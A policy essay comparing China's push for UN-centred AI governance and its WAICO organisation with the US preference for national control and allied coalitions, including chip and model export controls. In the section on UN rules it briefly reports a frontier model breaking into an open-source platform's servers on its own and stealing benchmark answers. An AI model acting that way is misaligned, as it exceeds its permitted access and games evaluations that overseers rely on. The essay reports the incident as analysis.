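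The best support for China's argument is that AI, in Xi's words, "encapsulates humanity's collective wisdom". Models do learn from text, pictures and code made by people all over the world. But someone who contributed a little to a product may deserve a share of the proceeds without deserving a vote on how it is run. And if contributing does entitle people to a vote, it also entitles them to one on Chinese models, since Chinese developers train on writing from the rest of the world too.

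### Export controls and China's need for chips

A right to develop AI could mean that other states must not interfere, for example by sabotaging a country's data centres. It could also mean that they must help, or at least sell the country what it needs. American chip controls violate the right only in the second sense, and few governments accept a general duty to sell. The 2024 resolution doesn't create one, because it leaves the terms of technology transfer to be agreed. China's emphasis on sovereignty makes the second reading harder to defend, because sovereign states ordinarily decide what may leave their territory.

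China could reply that the controls go beyond a refusal to sell. The United States also restricts what companies in other countries may do with American chips they have already bought, as with the November 2026 rule on remote access, and it has persuaded allies to restrict their own sales. This gives Washington some influence over other states' trade with China, which is closer to interference and is probably the strongest form of China's complaint.

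Critics say the principle is a cover for China's interest in getting chips, and some evidence supports them. Li complained about chip supply in the same speech in which he warned of monopoly. According to a commentary for the Kenyan broadcaster KBC, observers widely took Xi's remarks on national security as criticism of the American chip controls. The controls cover other countries too, but China would gain the most from ending them. Few developing countries would buy tens of thousands of advanced chips if they could.

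China's argument can be sound even though China stands to benefit from it, but that self-interest is a reason to check whether China applies the principle to itself. Its record is mixed. China defends its draft export licences for large AI models on security grounds, as the United States defends its chip controls, although the Chinese rules may turn out to be much less strict. China now needs a way to tell a legitimate security control from an "overstretched" one, and none of its six texts contains a test that another government could apply.

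Chinese commentators answer by pointing to what each country does with its finished models. *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026) cites the June order against Anthropic as proof that the United States turns AI into a weapon against others. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* in effect contrasts this with the free release of Kimi K3. The June order supports the third premise better than the chip controls do. It cut off users in allied as well as rival countries from a product many already used, and European lawmakers responded with new calls for digital independence. But Kimi K3 came out before China proposed its licences, and American companies say Chinese developers have been extracting technology from American models by training on their outputs. Beijing calls that charge "groundless", according to *China's Xi calls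 for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026).

### Sovereignty for states and for their citizens

The right in the second premise belongs to states, and Basu (2026) argues in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, that this is its purpose. In his view, China's leaders see AI governance as a way to entrench state control and want global rules that resemble their domestic ones. He cites the history of the internet. China objected to an American-led system of open information and shared governance and censored foreign websites, but for a long time few countries imitated it. Now Iran, Russia, India and Indonesia all block content or shut down the internet at times, and a principle of digital sovereignty would make such practices easier to defend.

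The official texts offer some support for his view. Under the 2023 initiative, a foreign company offering a chatbot in China would have to obey Chinese law "strictly", including its censorship rules. China also opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or to interfere with another country's "social order", and a government could easily apply either description to political criticism. Human rights come up several times in the resolution that China negotiated with other states in 2024, but not in the position paper that it wrote alone.

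Basu's second worry is that censorship could spread with the technology. A model from a Chinese company might refuse to discuss the right to protest, whatever country it is used in. Users can retrain an open-weight model to answer differently, so the danger is greatest for people who rely on a Chinese company's online service or who don't notice what the model leaves out.

The objection doesn't fully defeat the premise. Basu himself says that governments have mostly adopted information controls for domestic reasons, rather than simply copying China. Democracies also expect foreign companies to follow local law, and a small country may want digital sovereignty to protect its citizens from an American or Chinese platform. But China's version protects a government's choice of AI whatever its purpose, and includes no separate protection for citizens who disagree with that choice.

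Supporters also reply that the demand for a larger voice comes from developing countries themselves. The KBC commentary, by a specialist in China-Africa relations, argues that the demand "did not originate in Beijing" and grew out of a wider feeling that a few powerful countries had written the rules. The leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand spoke after Xi in Shanghai. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that the participating leaders agreed that all countries should share and govern AI. This is the host's summary of its guests' remarks, so it is weak evidence of how firmly they hold the view. The 140 sponsors of the 2024 resolution are better evidence that developing countries want help and want to be heard.

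It is unclear whether developing countries want China's whole programme. Basu wrote in May 2026 that they had not backed the institution China was proposing, but the 29 signatures in Shanghai two months later made that judgement out of date. He may well still be right, more broadly, that many of these governments use Chinese technology and attend Chinese seminars but also value human rights safeguards and want to keep dealing with Europe and the United States.

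### Why the rules should come from the UN

If AI's risks cross borders, some common rules would be useful, but it doesn't follow that 193 states should write them. Xue Lan, who heads an institute for the international governance of AI at Tsinghua University, gives a recent example of such a risk in Xue (2026), *推动全球人工智能治理制度构建* ("Building institutions for global AI governance"): in July a foreign frontier model broke into the servers of an open-source platform on its own and stole the answers to a benchmark test.

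China wants all states involved partly for fairness and partly for compliance. According to the white paper, states will widely recognize rules only if they took part in making them. But the white paper also concedes that multilateral bodies often fail to reach decisions or to act on them, and it blames countries that neglect their obligations. Requiring consensus makes agreement harder. If consensus has its usual diplomatic meaning, that nobody present objects, the United States could block a rule against export controls, and China could block a rule for inspecting Chinese labs.

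Xue writes, more candidly than the official texts, that nobody has resolved the conflict between including everyone and having effective rules, and that none of the existing mechanisms has worked well. He proposes dividing the work. Standards bodies and research institutes would handle technical matters such as the mutual recognition of safety tests, WAICO would help with those tests and with open-source training, and the great powers would discuss the most sensitive issues bilaterally or in small groups. China and the United States held such a government dialogue on AI in mid-September. Xue's plan is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the position paper's rejection of "small-circle governance". If the most dangerous capabilities are also the most sensitive subject, his plan would exclude most states from the most important decisions.

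Basu suspects that Beijing also chose the UN because it increasingly believes it can control the organization. China paid over 20 per cent of the UN's regular budget in 2025, up from less than 1 per cent in 2000, according to the white paper. These contributions give it influence with officials and agencies. But in the General Assembly China has one vote, like every other member, and it needed American cooperation to pass its 2024 resolution by consensus.

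### What China would share and what it would keep

China's proposals cover a lot of ground, but they leave some of the most important decisions where they are now:

| Subject | China's proposal | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| International rules | States agree on them by consensus, mainly at the UN | All participating states |
| Chips and supply chains | States keep trade open and avoid exclusive blocs | Exporting states, within agreed limits |
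| Models | Developers release them openly, except for sensitive technology | Developers and their home governments |
| Training, data and equipment | Leading countries help developing ones | Mostly the donors |
| Safety tests | States agree on standards and recognize each other's results | Not specified |
| Training and release of frontier models in China | None | Chinese companies and authorities |

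China's proposals on safety testing come closest to shared control over frontier models. The initiative called for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, and the position paper called for a global system to assess the risks of large models. But China has not proposed that outsiders test its models under such a system, or that a bad result could stop a release. Together, those two measures would give other states real power over Chinese labs. Under the mutual recognition in China's Action Plan, each country would normally test its own models and the others would accept the results.

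When outsiders ask about China's own models, the Chinese government mostly answers that it is already keeping them safe. Xi told the Shanghai conference that China was continuously improving its laws, technical norms and ethical principles so that AI would remain controllable. That may be true, but it describes national control. Releasing models openly doesn't give other states a share in the decisions either. A ministry in Nairobi can download Kimi K3, adapt it and keep it for good, which is more than most American developers allow with their best models. But it had no say in whether Moonshot should build the model or how much testing was enough, and it will have none in whether China licenses the next one for export.

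## The World AI Cooperation Organization: what the founding agreement creates

Kenya, whose ministries had no say over Kimi K3, was among the first countries to sign the agreement that founds WAICO. Membership should give Kenya a seat on a council, help with training and technology, and introductions to suppliers. It does not seem to give Kenya any authority over the companies that build frontier models, in China or elsewhere. By November 2026, WAICO had 38 signatories and was based in Shanghai, but Chinese officials were still setting it up.

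### From Li Qiang's proposal to 38 signatures

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization on 26 July 2025. According to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025), its purpose was to support "open, inclusive and equitable" AI development and governance. Few governments would object to that goal, and it left open what the organization would do.

Preparations took about a year. Chinese officials said at a State Council Information Office press conference on 17 June 2026 that they were speeding up the work, CGTN (2026) reported. They described the organization as an answer to the Global South's call to narrow the digital divide. A month later, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Pakistan and Laos sent their foreign ministers, Indonesia its coordinating minister for economic affairs, and Kazakhstan a deputy prime minister who is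 also its minister for AI, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

The signatories met the next day to discuss how to build and run the organization. China's foreign ministry and its main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, hosted the meeting, according to a report on the Chinese portal Sina, *世界人工智能合作组织(WAICO)推进会成功召开* (2026) (roughly, "Meeting to advance WAICO held successfully"). The agenda covered industrial cooperation as well as global governance. The planning agency's role suggests that China sees WAICO as a tool of economic policy as much as of diplomacy.

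Eight more countries signed within about two weeks. Dominica signed on 30 July and seven others on 31 July, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik (2026). Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while diplomats posted to China signed for several others, as Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) shows. On 9 November, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun put the number of founding members at 38, the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai (2026) reported, so only one more country had joined in more than three months.

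### Purposes, Council and Secretariat

The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organization. It is not a UN agency, although it is supposed to follow the purposes of the UN Charter. The foreign ministry describes the organization's aim as promoting international cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) also lists wider access to AI technologies and services as an objective.

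The most detailed account of how the organization will work is *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China. It describes a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can set up subsidiary bodies and working groups. Any state may join, and the Council may admit non-member states and intergovernmental organizations as observers. The United States could therefore attend without joining if the Council agreed.

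SESEC lists three priorities for the organization's work:

- It will build members' capacity to use AI through policy exchanges, technological cooperation, training and joint research.
- It will match countries that need AI systems with suppliers, and encourage members to develop open-source software together.
- It will support the UN, in particular by helping to carry out the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, and the Sustainable Development Goals.

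The value of a Council seat depends on the voting rules and the budget. Neither the foreign ministry's announcement nor SESEC's account explains these, or how a member can leave. If each member had one vote and a simple majority were enough, 20 of the 38 members could outvote China. Under a consensus rule, China could block any decision, and so could every other member, including Lesotho. Votes could also be weighted by members' financial contributions. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also initiated, votes depend mainly on how much capital a member has subscribed. China holds more than a quarter of the votes, enough to block the bank's most important decisions, which need three-quarters.

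Even if the votes are equal, money could give the host more influence. An organization that gets most of its staff, offices and projects from its host will find it hard to do things the host dislikes. WAICO was still choosing its leaders when SESEC wrote. The nationality of the first head and the division of the budget will be good evidence of how independent it is.

### Whether it can bind, inspect or punish

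Russia's method of joining offers a clue to WAICO's powers. Russia's 1995 law on international treaties requires parliament to ratify an agreement to join an international organization if the agreement hands over some of the state's powers or makes the organization's decisions legally binding on Russia. The government instead accepted the WAICO agreement by decree and told the foreign ministry to notify China, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. Russian officials apparently concluded that the Council could not bind Russia. If so, it presumably cannot bind other members either.

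China sent the agreement to its legislature for ratification, but this is not much evidence that the organization has strong powers. Chinese law requires ratification for several kinds of treaty, including any whose parties agreed to require it.

The priorities that SESEC lists point the same way. They all depend on voluntary cooperation, and SESEC reports that the organization respects national sovereignty. Neither its account nor the foreign ministry's mentions inspectors like the IAEA's, a duty to report on frontier models, or a penalty for a member that breaks a promise. Compared with the seven functions an international AI body might have, WAICO looks like this:

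| Function | What WAICO offers |
|---|---|
| Forum | A Council of member states, with observers |
| Scientific advice | No scientific panel announced, though the Council could create a working group |
| Standards | A general aim of safe, ethical and trustworthy AI, but no announced power to set binding rules |
| Technical aid | Its main task: training, joint research and help in finding technology |
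| Inspection | No announced power |
| Enforcement | No announced power |
| Joint development | Joint research and open-source projects, but no shared frontier model or computing centre announced |

Nothing announced so far would let WAICO control advanced AI. It could informally penalize a member by withholding aid, which might worry a small country that has come to rely on its training and equipment. But losing aid would not worry China, which is likely to provide most of it and is the only signatory with several developers near the frontier.

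The Council could ask for more, and nothing obvious prevents a working group from drafting a common safety test and inviting Alibaba or Moonshot to take it. Chinese participation would be a real step towards shared oversight. But the companies and the Chinese government would decide whether to take part, and the other members could not stop a release if a model did badly.

### Whether the agreement is in force

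A state that signs a treaty of this kind usually becomes bound by it only after ratifying or accepting it at home and notifying the depositary, the government that keeps the official record. Treaties normally take effect once a certain number of states have done this. Between signing and becoming bound, a state's main duty is not to undermine the treaty.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Guo said three days later that China was the first country to ratify it. Vesti reported on 18 November that Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, had signed the decree accepting the agreement.

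Klerk, a Russian business news site, gives 26 November as the date of both Russia's decree and the WAICO agreement's entry into force, but the date probably belongs only to the decree. A Russian decree could bring a treaty among 38 countries into force only if Russia's acceptance completed the required number. On 9 November, Guo spoke of China's commitment to the preparations and of turning WAICO into a working organization, which is also consistent with WAICO not yet existing legally.

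There was no good evidence at the start of December that the agreement was in force. Xi announced WAICO's establishment in July, and Chinese officials have since called the signatories founding members, but they were describing a political launch. When the agreement takes legal effect depends on how quickly other governments approve it. Giving WAICO so little power may have one advantage, since governments should find it easier to approve an agreement that demands less of them.

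### Who has joined and who has not

SESEC's list of the first 37 members, which counts Russia as part of Asia, shows where WAICO's support comes from. Within each group, the countries with the most people come first:

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (16) | China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia, Myanmar, Uzbekistan, Malaysia, Kazakhstan, Cambodia, Tajikistan, Laos, Kyrgyzstan, Oman | Vietnam, Iran, Brunei |
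| Africa (13) | Ethiopia, South Africa, Kenya, Algeria, Mozambique, Cameroon, Zambia, Senegal, Congo (Brazzaville), Lesotho | Tanzania, Sudan, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Venezuela, Cuba, Nicaragua | Dominica |
| Europe (3) | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

SESEC repeats a Chinese science exchange centre's estimate that these countries account for nearly half of the world's land and people. The estimate is somewhat high for population, since by ordinary figures they have about 3.3 billion people, or 40 per cent of humanity, including 1.4 billion in China.

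The list has no member of the European Union or the G7, and no South Korea, India, Australia or Singapore. The United States, China and South Korea produced the most notable AI models in 2025, and of these only China has joined. An organization of one leading AI power and dozens of countries that mostly buy or download their AI can do a lot of teaching and trading. But any rules it made for frontier developers would apply almost entirely to Chinese ones, so China would have to agree to be the main country regulated.

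Membership closely follows some of China's existing partnerships. Nine of the ten countries that were in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation in 2025, a security and economic grouping led by China and Russia, have signed, all except India. Seven of the eleven members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, have also signed. Support is weaker in Africa, where fewer than a quarter of the African Union's 55 members have signed, despite years of Chinese investment and Xi's promise of an AI centre for the Union.

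Russia and Iran are under heavy American sanctions and have reason to want another source of technology, but Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Malaysia do plenty of business with both the United States and China, so WAICO is not just a club of America's opponents. Joining doesn't require members to give up American products, which makes it a weak sign of loyalty to China, as sponsoring the 2024 UN resolution was. Even so, over 140 states sponsored that resolution, and about a quarter as many have signed up to WAICO. Some of the others may be waiting to see what it does.

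### What China has promised, and to whom

The most concrete offers linked to WAICO are China's own promises. Xi announced the 5,000 training places and the AI centres for six regional organizations at the conference that launched WAICO, and press reports often describe them together with the new organization. But China controls the programmes' funding and decisions. Unless it puts them under WAICO's management, the Council will not be able to choose the trainees or complain officially if China doesn't provide the places.

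A country doesn't have to join WAICO to benefit from it. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* lists BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation among the regional groupings due to receive centres. India belongs to both but hasn't joined WAICO, and it joined the US-led Pax Silica in February 2026.

The amounts are also small. If China reserved all 5,000 places for the other 37 signatories, each would get about 27 a year. That could make a real difference to the civil service of Dominica, which serves some 70,000 people, but hardly any to Indonesia's, which serves more than 280 million.

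Analysts interviewed by Reuters and cited by Financial Express divide power over AI into four layers: chips, the ability to train models, access to the latest finished models, and influence over standards. China's offers help much more with some of these than with others. It has not promised WAICO members any chips, which Chinese developers themselves lack. Training courses and joint research could teach people to adapt models, and eventually perhaps to build small ones. China can help most with finished models, since its developers already publish good ones. But these companies can stop publishing them, and the Chinese government is preparing to license their export. Members might gain influence over standards through the Council, depending on how it votes and what it chooses to discuss.

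WAICO's matching service may prove more valuable than the courses. Suppose Tanzania's health ministry wants software that can read chest X-rays in clinics with poor internet connections. A large American company may not want such a small contract, and the ministry may not know which smaller developers to trust. WAICO could collect such requests, find suppliers, and let other members with the same problem share the cost. A fair service would include suppliers from India, Europe and the United States whenever they had the better product. If almost all the products on offer were Chinese, WAICO would be closer to an export agency for China.

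### A bloc before UN votes

Since WAICO cannot give orders, its political influence may come from helping members agree on a position before they vote elsewhere. Supporting the UN is one of its three priorities, and Klerk lists aligning national AI strategies among its tasks. A group that meets regularly and has a secretariat to prepare drafts can vote together more easily than 38 governments that consult each other one by one.

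A November 2026 vote gives some idea of what such a group might achieve. The UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, adopted a Russian resolution on AI with 79 votes in favour, 57 against and 42 abstentions, according to the Russian technology site CNews (2026). The resolution calls for wider access to technology for developing countries and warns against a monopoly of a few companies and states. It also requires respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life and excludes military uses. By Russia's account, given by its deputy UN representative, Dmitry Chumakov, Western governments resisted the parts on sharing technology and used "various tricks" to justify themselves.

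The resolution passed by 22 votes, 79 to 57. Abstentions don't count towards the result, so 38 countries voting together could decide a vote this close. If 38 supporters had abstained, the resolution would have lost by 41 votes to 57. Three of its five sponsors, Russia, Belarus and Nicaragua, are WAICO members.

But Russia won this vote while WAICO was still being set up, so such a majority evidently doesn't depend on it. The bloc would also have limited use, because Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations that the United States can ignore. The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December. The Russian text contains a stronger claim about monopoly than the 2024 resolution, but has much weaker backing, since the earlier resolution passed by consensus with American support. If WAICO makes such victories easier, it may encourage its members to seek votes instead of wording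 that the main AI powers would accept.

People also disagree about whether WAICO helps the UN or competes with it. Caixin, a Chinese business news organization, described it as an effort to shape technology governance outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review. António Guterres, who attended the signing, saw it more favourably, calling it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, as KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* reports. These descriptions can both be true, because WAICO answers to its own members and not to the General Assembly but could still carry out UN programmes. It would come into conflict with the UN if its Council adopted positions on subjects that all 193 UN members were still negotiating.

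### A channel for Chinese standards

SESEC, which works on European standards, is concerned that members may end up adopting standards led by China, even if the organization is formally open to other ideas, because most of them have limited technical capability of their own. SESEC compares this pattern to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, but leaves open whether it will happen here.

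This could happen without a Council vote. Officials who train on Chinese systems learn Chinese ways of testing and documenting them. When they write a contract for a hospital or a tax office, they are likely to ask for what they know, and Chinese suppliers will already meet the requirements. Other members can save money by copying the contract. After some years, a European or Indian company has to follow a shared practice that nobody formally agreed to.

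American and European companies spread their own practices in much the same way, and a poor country that follows somebody's tested standard may be better off than one with none. The danger is that the country can't switch later. A government can protect itself by requiring open file formats, keeping its data where another supplier can use it, and sending some of its staff to train elsewhere. WAICO could help with this if its courses covered several countries' systems. SESEC's concern is reasonable, but it is a prediction about an organization that has not yet run a programme. The first training materials and contracts will be much better evidence.

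### The members' own reasons

China's case for WAICO starts with the underrepresentation of developing countries. Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026) (roughly, "Global AI governance depends on action"), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, argues that governance has fallen far behind the technology, that existing efforts are badly fragmented, and that developing countries have far too little voice in them. It presents China's quick ratification of the WAICO agreement as proof of sincerity. A new organization can give these countries more of a voice, but it is harder to see how adding another body reduces fragmentation. SESEC describes WAICO as a counterpart, aimed at developing countries, to the Global Partnership on AI, a group linked to the OECD's AI principles. Having separate organizations for different groups of countries could leave AI governance more divided than before.

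Kazakhstan has been among the most enthusiastic members. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership in founding WAICO and said the organization could become a leading international institution that shapes the future of AI, according to KBC. Kazakhstan borders both China and Russia and has a minister for AI, but it has no developer of frontier AI. As a founding member, it has a chance to influence WAICO's rules and senior appointments before they are settled, a chance it could hardly expect in a body created by the G7.

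Russia seems to be interested in WAICO partly for the sake of its relationship with China. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, has described AI as a further area of cooperation between Moscow and Beijing, Vesti reported. Russia also promotes its views on AI through the UN's Global Dialogue, BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and ASEAN, according to Klerk, so it has little need of WAICO for that purpose.

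Smaller members have less choice. Togo and Lesotho cannot send experts to every AI meeting, and neither has much to offer a large American supplier. For them, an organization that pays for training and passes on requests for technology could be worth joining even if it never makes a rule. They also risk very little by joining, as long as they can still buy from any supplier they like.

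## The case for national control and allied coalitions

The United States rejects the kind of global governance that China proposes, and relies on national rules and allied coalitions instead. This suits American companies, which lead the field, but there are also serious arguments for it. A government can't safely share security secrets with its rivals. Unlike elected leaders, a world body doesn't answer to voters. Global institutions are slow, and authoritarian states may gain control of them. If someone has to lead in AI, it is safer for democracies to do so.

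### What American officials have said

The main text is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. The administration offered any country willing to join its AI alliance the whole American "technology stack", from chips and models to standards. It complained that the UN, the OECD, the G7 and other bodies had produced too many burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had influenced some of this work to shape surveillance standards. It proposed to argue harder inside these bodies and to agree more export controls with selected partners, so that the United States would not rely only on multilateral treaty bodies.

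Officials soon took a harder line in public. On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to control AI centrally or govern it globally, according to the United Nations transcript. On 27 October the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), delivered to a General Assembly committee, called such efforts "counterproductive" and said that AI governance must respect national sovereignty. Kratsios repeated the position at the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, saying "We totally reject global governance of AI."

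He gave his reasons in the same speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). He said that governance "must be local" because different peoples have different needs, and that central control in the name of safety would slow the spread of AI, protect dominant companies and make tyranny easier. Instead he offered "real AI sovereignty", meaning that a country buys the best American technology now, runs it on its own territory and lets its own companies catch up. Several US agencies and a new World Bank fund would help poorer countries pay, and a branch of the Peace Corps would send technical volunteers. Much of this resembles what China offers.

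Despite this rejection, the United States signed the summit's Delhi Declaration, as did 91 other countries and organizations, including China, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. But it sent only a senior adviser to speak at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI in July (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

The newest White House documents set only light controls on AI at home. Nothing enforces the September accord with six companies, which President Trump called "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). On the day he signed it, he also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which is to report on the technology's risks and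 opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### Secrets that a rival could use

Anyone who wants to control a frontier model has to know what it can do and how its safeguards fail, and that knowledge is dangerous. A person who knows how to get around the safeguards may be able to use the model to break into computers. A UN inspectorate would probably employ Russian and Chinese staff alongside Americans, and each government would have a strong reason to ask its nationals what they had learned.

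National control avoids this problem, because a government can choose whom to tell. Tanner and colleagues report that the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch, so a government can keep secrets from rivals and still cooperate with allies.

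Rivals have made agreements for decades about weapons whose designs they kept secret, which weakens the argument. The United States called compliance with arms control agreements "essential" in the same statement in which it called UN control of AI counterproductive. A state can promise to limit what it builds, and accept some checks, without revealing its designs. The need for secrecy is a good reason not to give a world body the weights of a frontier model or a list of unrepaired security flaws, but a much weaker reason to refuse any common limit on training or release.

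Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, it did not explain the security concern in any detail in its letter, and the company had to work it out from conversations and a report it had seen.

### Who answers to voters

American voters can remove a president whose AI policy they dislike, and American courts can overturn his orders. Voters don't elect the UN Secretary-General or WAICO's Council, so a citizen who objected to a rule made by 193 states would have to persuade her own government, which would then have to persuade most of the others. National rules also let countries make different choices. India and Norway, for example, may reasonably want different things from a chatbot that advises patients.

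But more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States, according to figures Kratsios gave in New Delhi. These users, at least 750 million people, have no vote on the government that can switch off their access, while their own governments would at least have a seat if the UN governed AI.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into tiers for access to AI exports and put India in the second tier. The Trump administration dropped the rule. India's access improved because of a US election in which Indians could not vote, and another election could reverse the change.

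The argument also doesn't justify national control in China, where leaders don't face competitive elections. If every state controls its own developers, a government that voters can't remove will control some of the world's most capable models. A defender of the American position could fairly reply that a UN body wouldn't fix this, because Beijing would choose China's delegates. Elections are a reason to trust some governments more than others, so they support the case for a coalition of democracies more than the case for national control in general.

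### Slow institutions and captured ones

UN members committed in 2024 to a dialogue on AI governance, held the first session in July 2026, and will hold the next in May 2027. By contrast, the June order against Anthropic took effect within hours. A body that meets once a year can't decide on each new model when developers release stronger ones every few months.

Acting quickly also has drawbacks. The order was so broad, and came with so little notice, that American customers lost the models too. A slower process might have produced a narrower order.

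The worry about capture is stronger. Basu expects China to coordinate WAICO members' positions at the UN, where governments that censor their citizens could then outvote those that don't.

Basu's own evidence also supports the best objection, that American withdrawal makes capture easier. The Trump administration has cut the State Department's staff and budget for cyber diplomacy. It has also left the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build technical skills. Chinese companies and academics are filling the gap. A government that feared Chinese influence over standards would presumably send more people to the meetings. Axios (2025) also pointed out that if there is an AI disaster, the United States may not be part of any global agreement on how to deal with it.

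Other governments worry that the West will control AI governance. In the September 2025 debate, Russia's delegate complained that Western states were overrepresented on the Security Council and might impose self-serving rules. Russia has its own interests here, but Sierra Leone's foreign minister raised a similar concern and asked for a global framework because so few countries and companies hold so much power.

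National regulators can also be influenced by the companies they regulate. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and is investigating several AI companies, has warned that corporations may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. Under the September accord, the companies hire their own auditors.

### Is a democratic lead safer?

If the most capable models belong to the United States and its allies, courts, journalists and voters have some chance of stopping their misuse, much more than opponents would have if the models belonged to a dictatorship. Kratsios warned the Security Council that overregulation would make the use of AI for "tyranny and conquest" more likely.

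A lead also gives early warning. The White House argued in its Action Plan that dangers in American models are a preview of what adversaries will have later. If an American model can find flaws in the software that runs power stations six months before any rival's model can, the operators have six months to repair them. The United States gave defenders a similar head start in late June 2026, when it let organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure use Anthropic's Mythos 5 before most other customers regained access. I think this is the best part of the American case, because shared control could easily delay such a head start or give attackers the same one.

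The head start is short, though, with the best Chinese models months behind American ones, and trying to widen it gives developers on both sides a reason to hurry. A government is more likely to use its lead for careful testing if it takes the dangers seriously, but Kratsios dismissed "so-called existential risk" as one of several "ideological fixations". Finally, the argument depends on a democratic government accepting limits on its own use of AI, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a reason to doubt that it will.

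### Chips and rented computing power

American control over other countries' AI starts with export licences for chips. The Action Plan proposed going further, with new controls on the components of chipmaking machines and features that would let officials check which country a chip is in.

It also recommended a response to allies that sell China what the United States won't. Washington should first encourage them to copy its controls. If they refuse, it should use tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* criticized the plan for describing partners mostly as potential customers or obstacles to bring into line. The threat probably makes the controls more effective, since a ban on exporting American chipmaking equipment achieves little if a Japanese or Dutch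 company can fill the order, but it also means the allies' cooperation is not entirely voluntary.

Renting chips abroad was long a gap in this system. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department told companies that giving foreigners remote access to cloud software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The licence rule of November 2026 narrows the gap, even for data centres in third countries, whose governments did not write the rule. Washington now has a say in whom a data centre in Malaysia may serve, though Malaysia still decides whether to allow it on its land.

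### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The June order extended this kind of control from chips to models. Three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed letter", which tells a specific exporter that it needs a licence. The department counted online access to the models as an export so that the order would cover their users.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when goods might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the concern about foreign intelligence had some factual basis, but they knew of no precedent for restricting every foreigner on that basis. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn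 the order.

Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same software flaws without anyone bypassing their safeguards. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. But the company thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law.

The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the rule on Mythos 5, and more than 100 American companies and agencies got access. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity to the government, in addition to its promises on security and future standards. Lutnick kept the option of restoring the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises, according to *US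 lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

A national government can restrain one of the world's most valuable AI companies in an evening. It can also get more than the law requires. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable. After the directive, the company promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). An executive order signed ten days before the directive had made such access voluntary.

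Foreign users had no such bargaining power. American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 first, while users elsewhere had to wait, even in Britain and Japan, two of America's closest allies. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch". Four months earlier, Kratsios had promised countries that bought American AI infrastructure, "They build it; it's yours." That may be true of a data centre, but a closed model stays with its developer, which has to obey the American government.

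### The Pentagon against Anthropic

The government has also punished Anthropic for restricting a model too much. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). Such a label can shut a supplier out of defence work.

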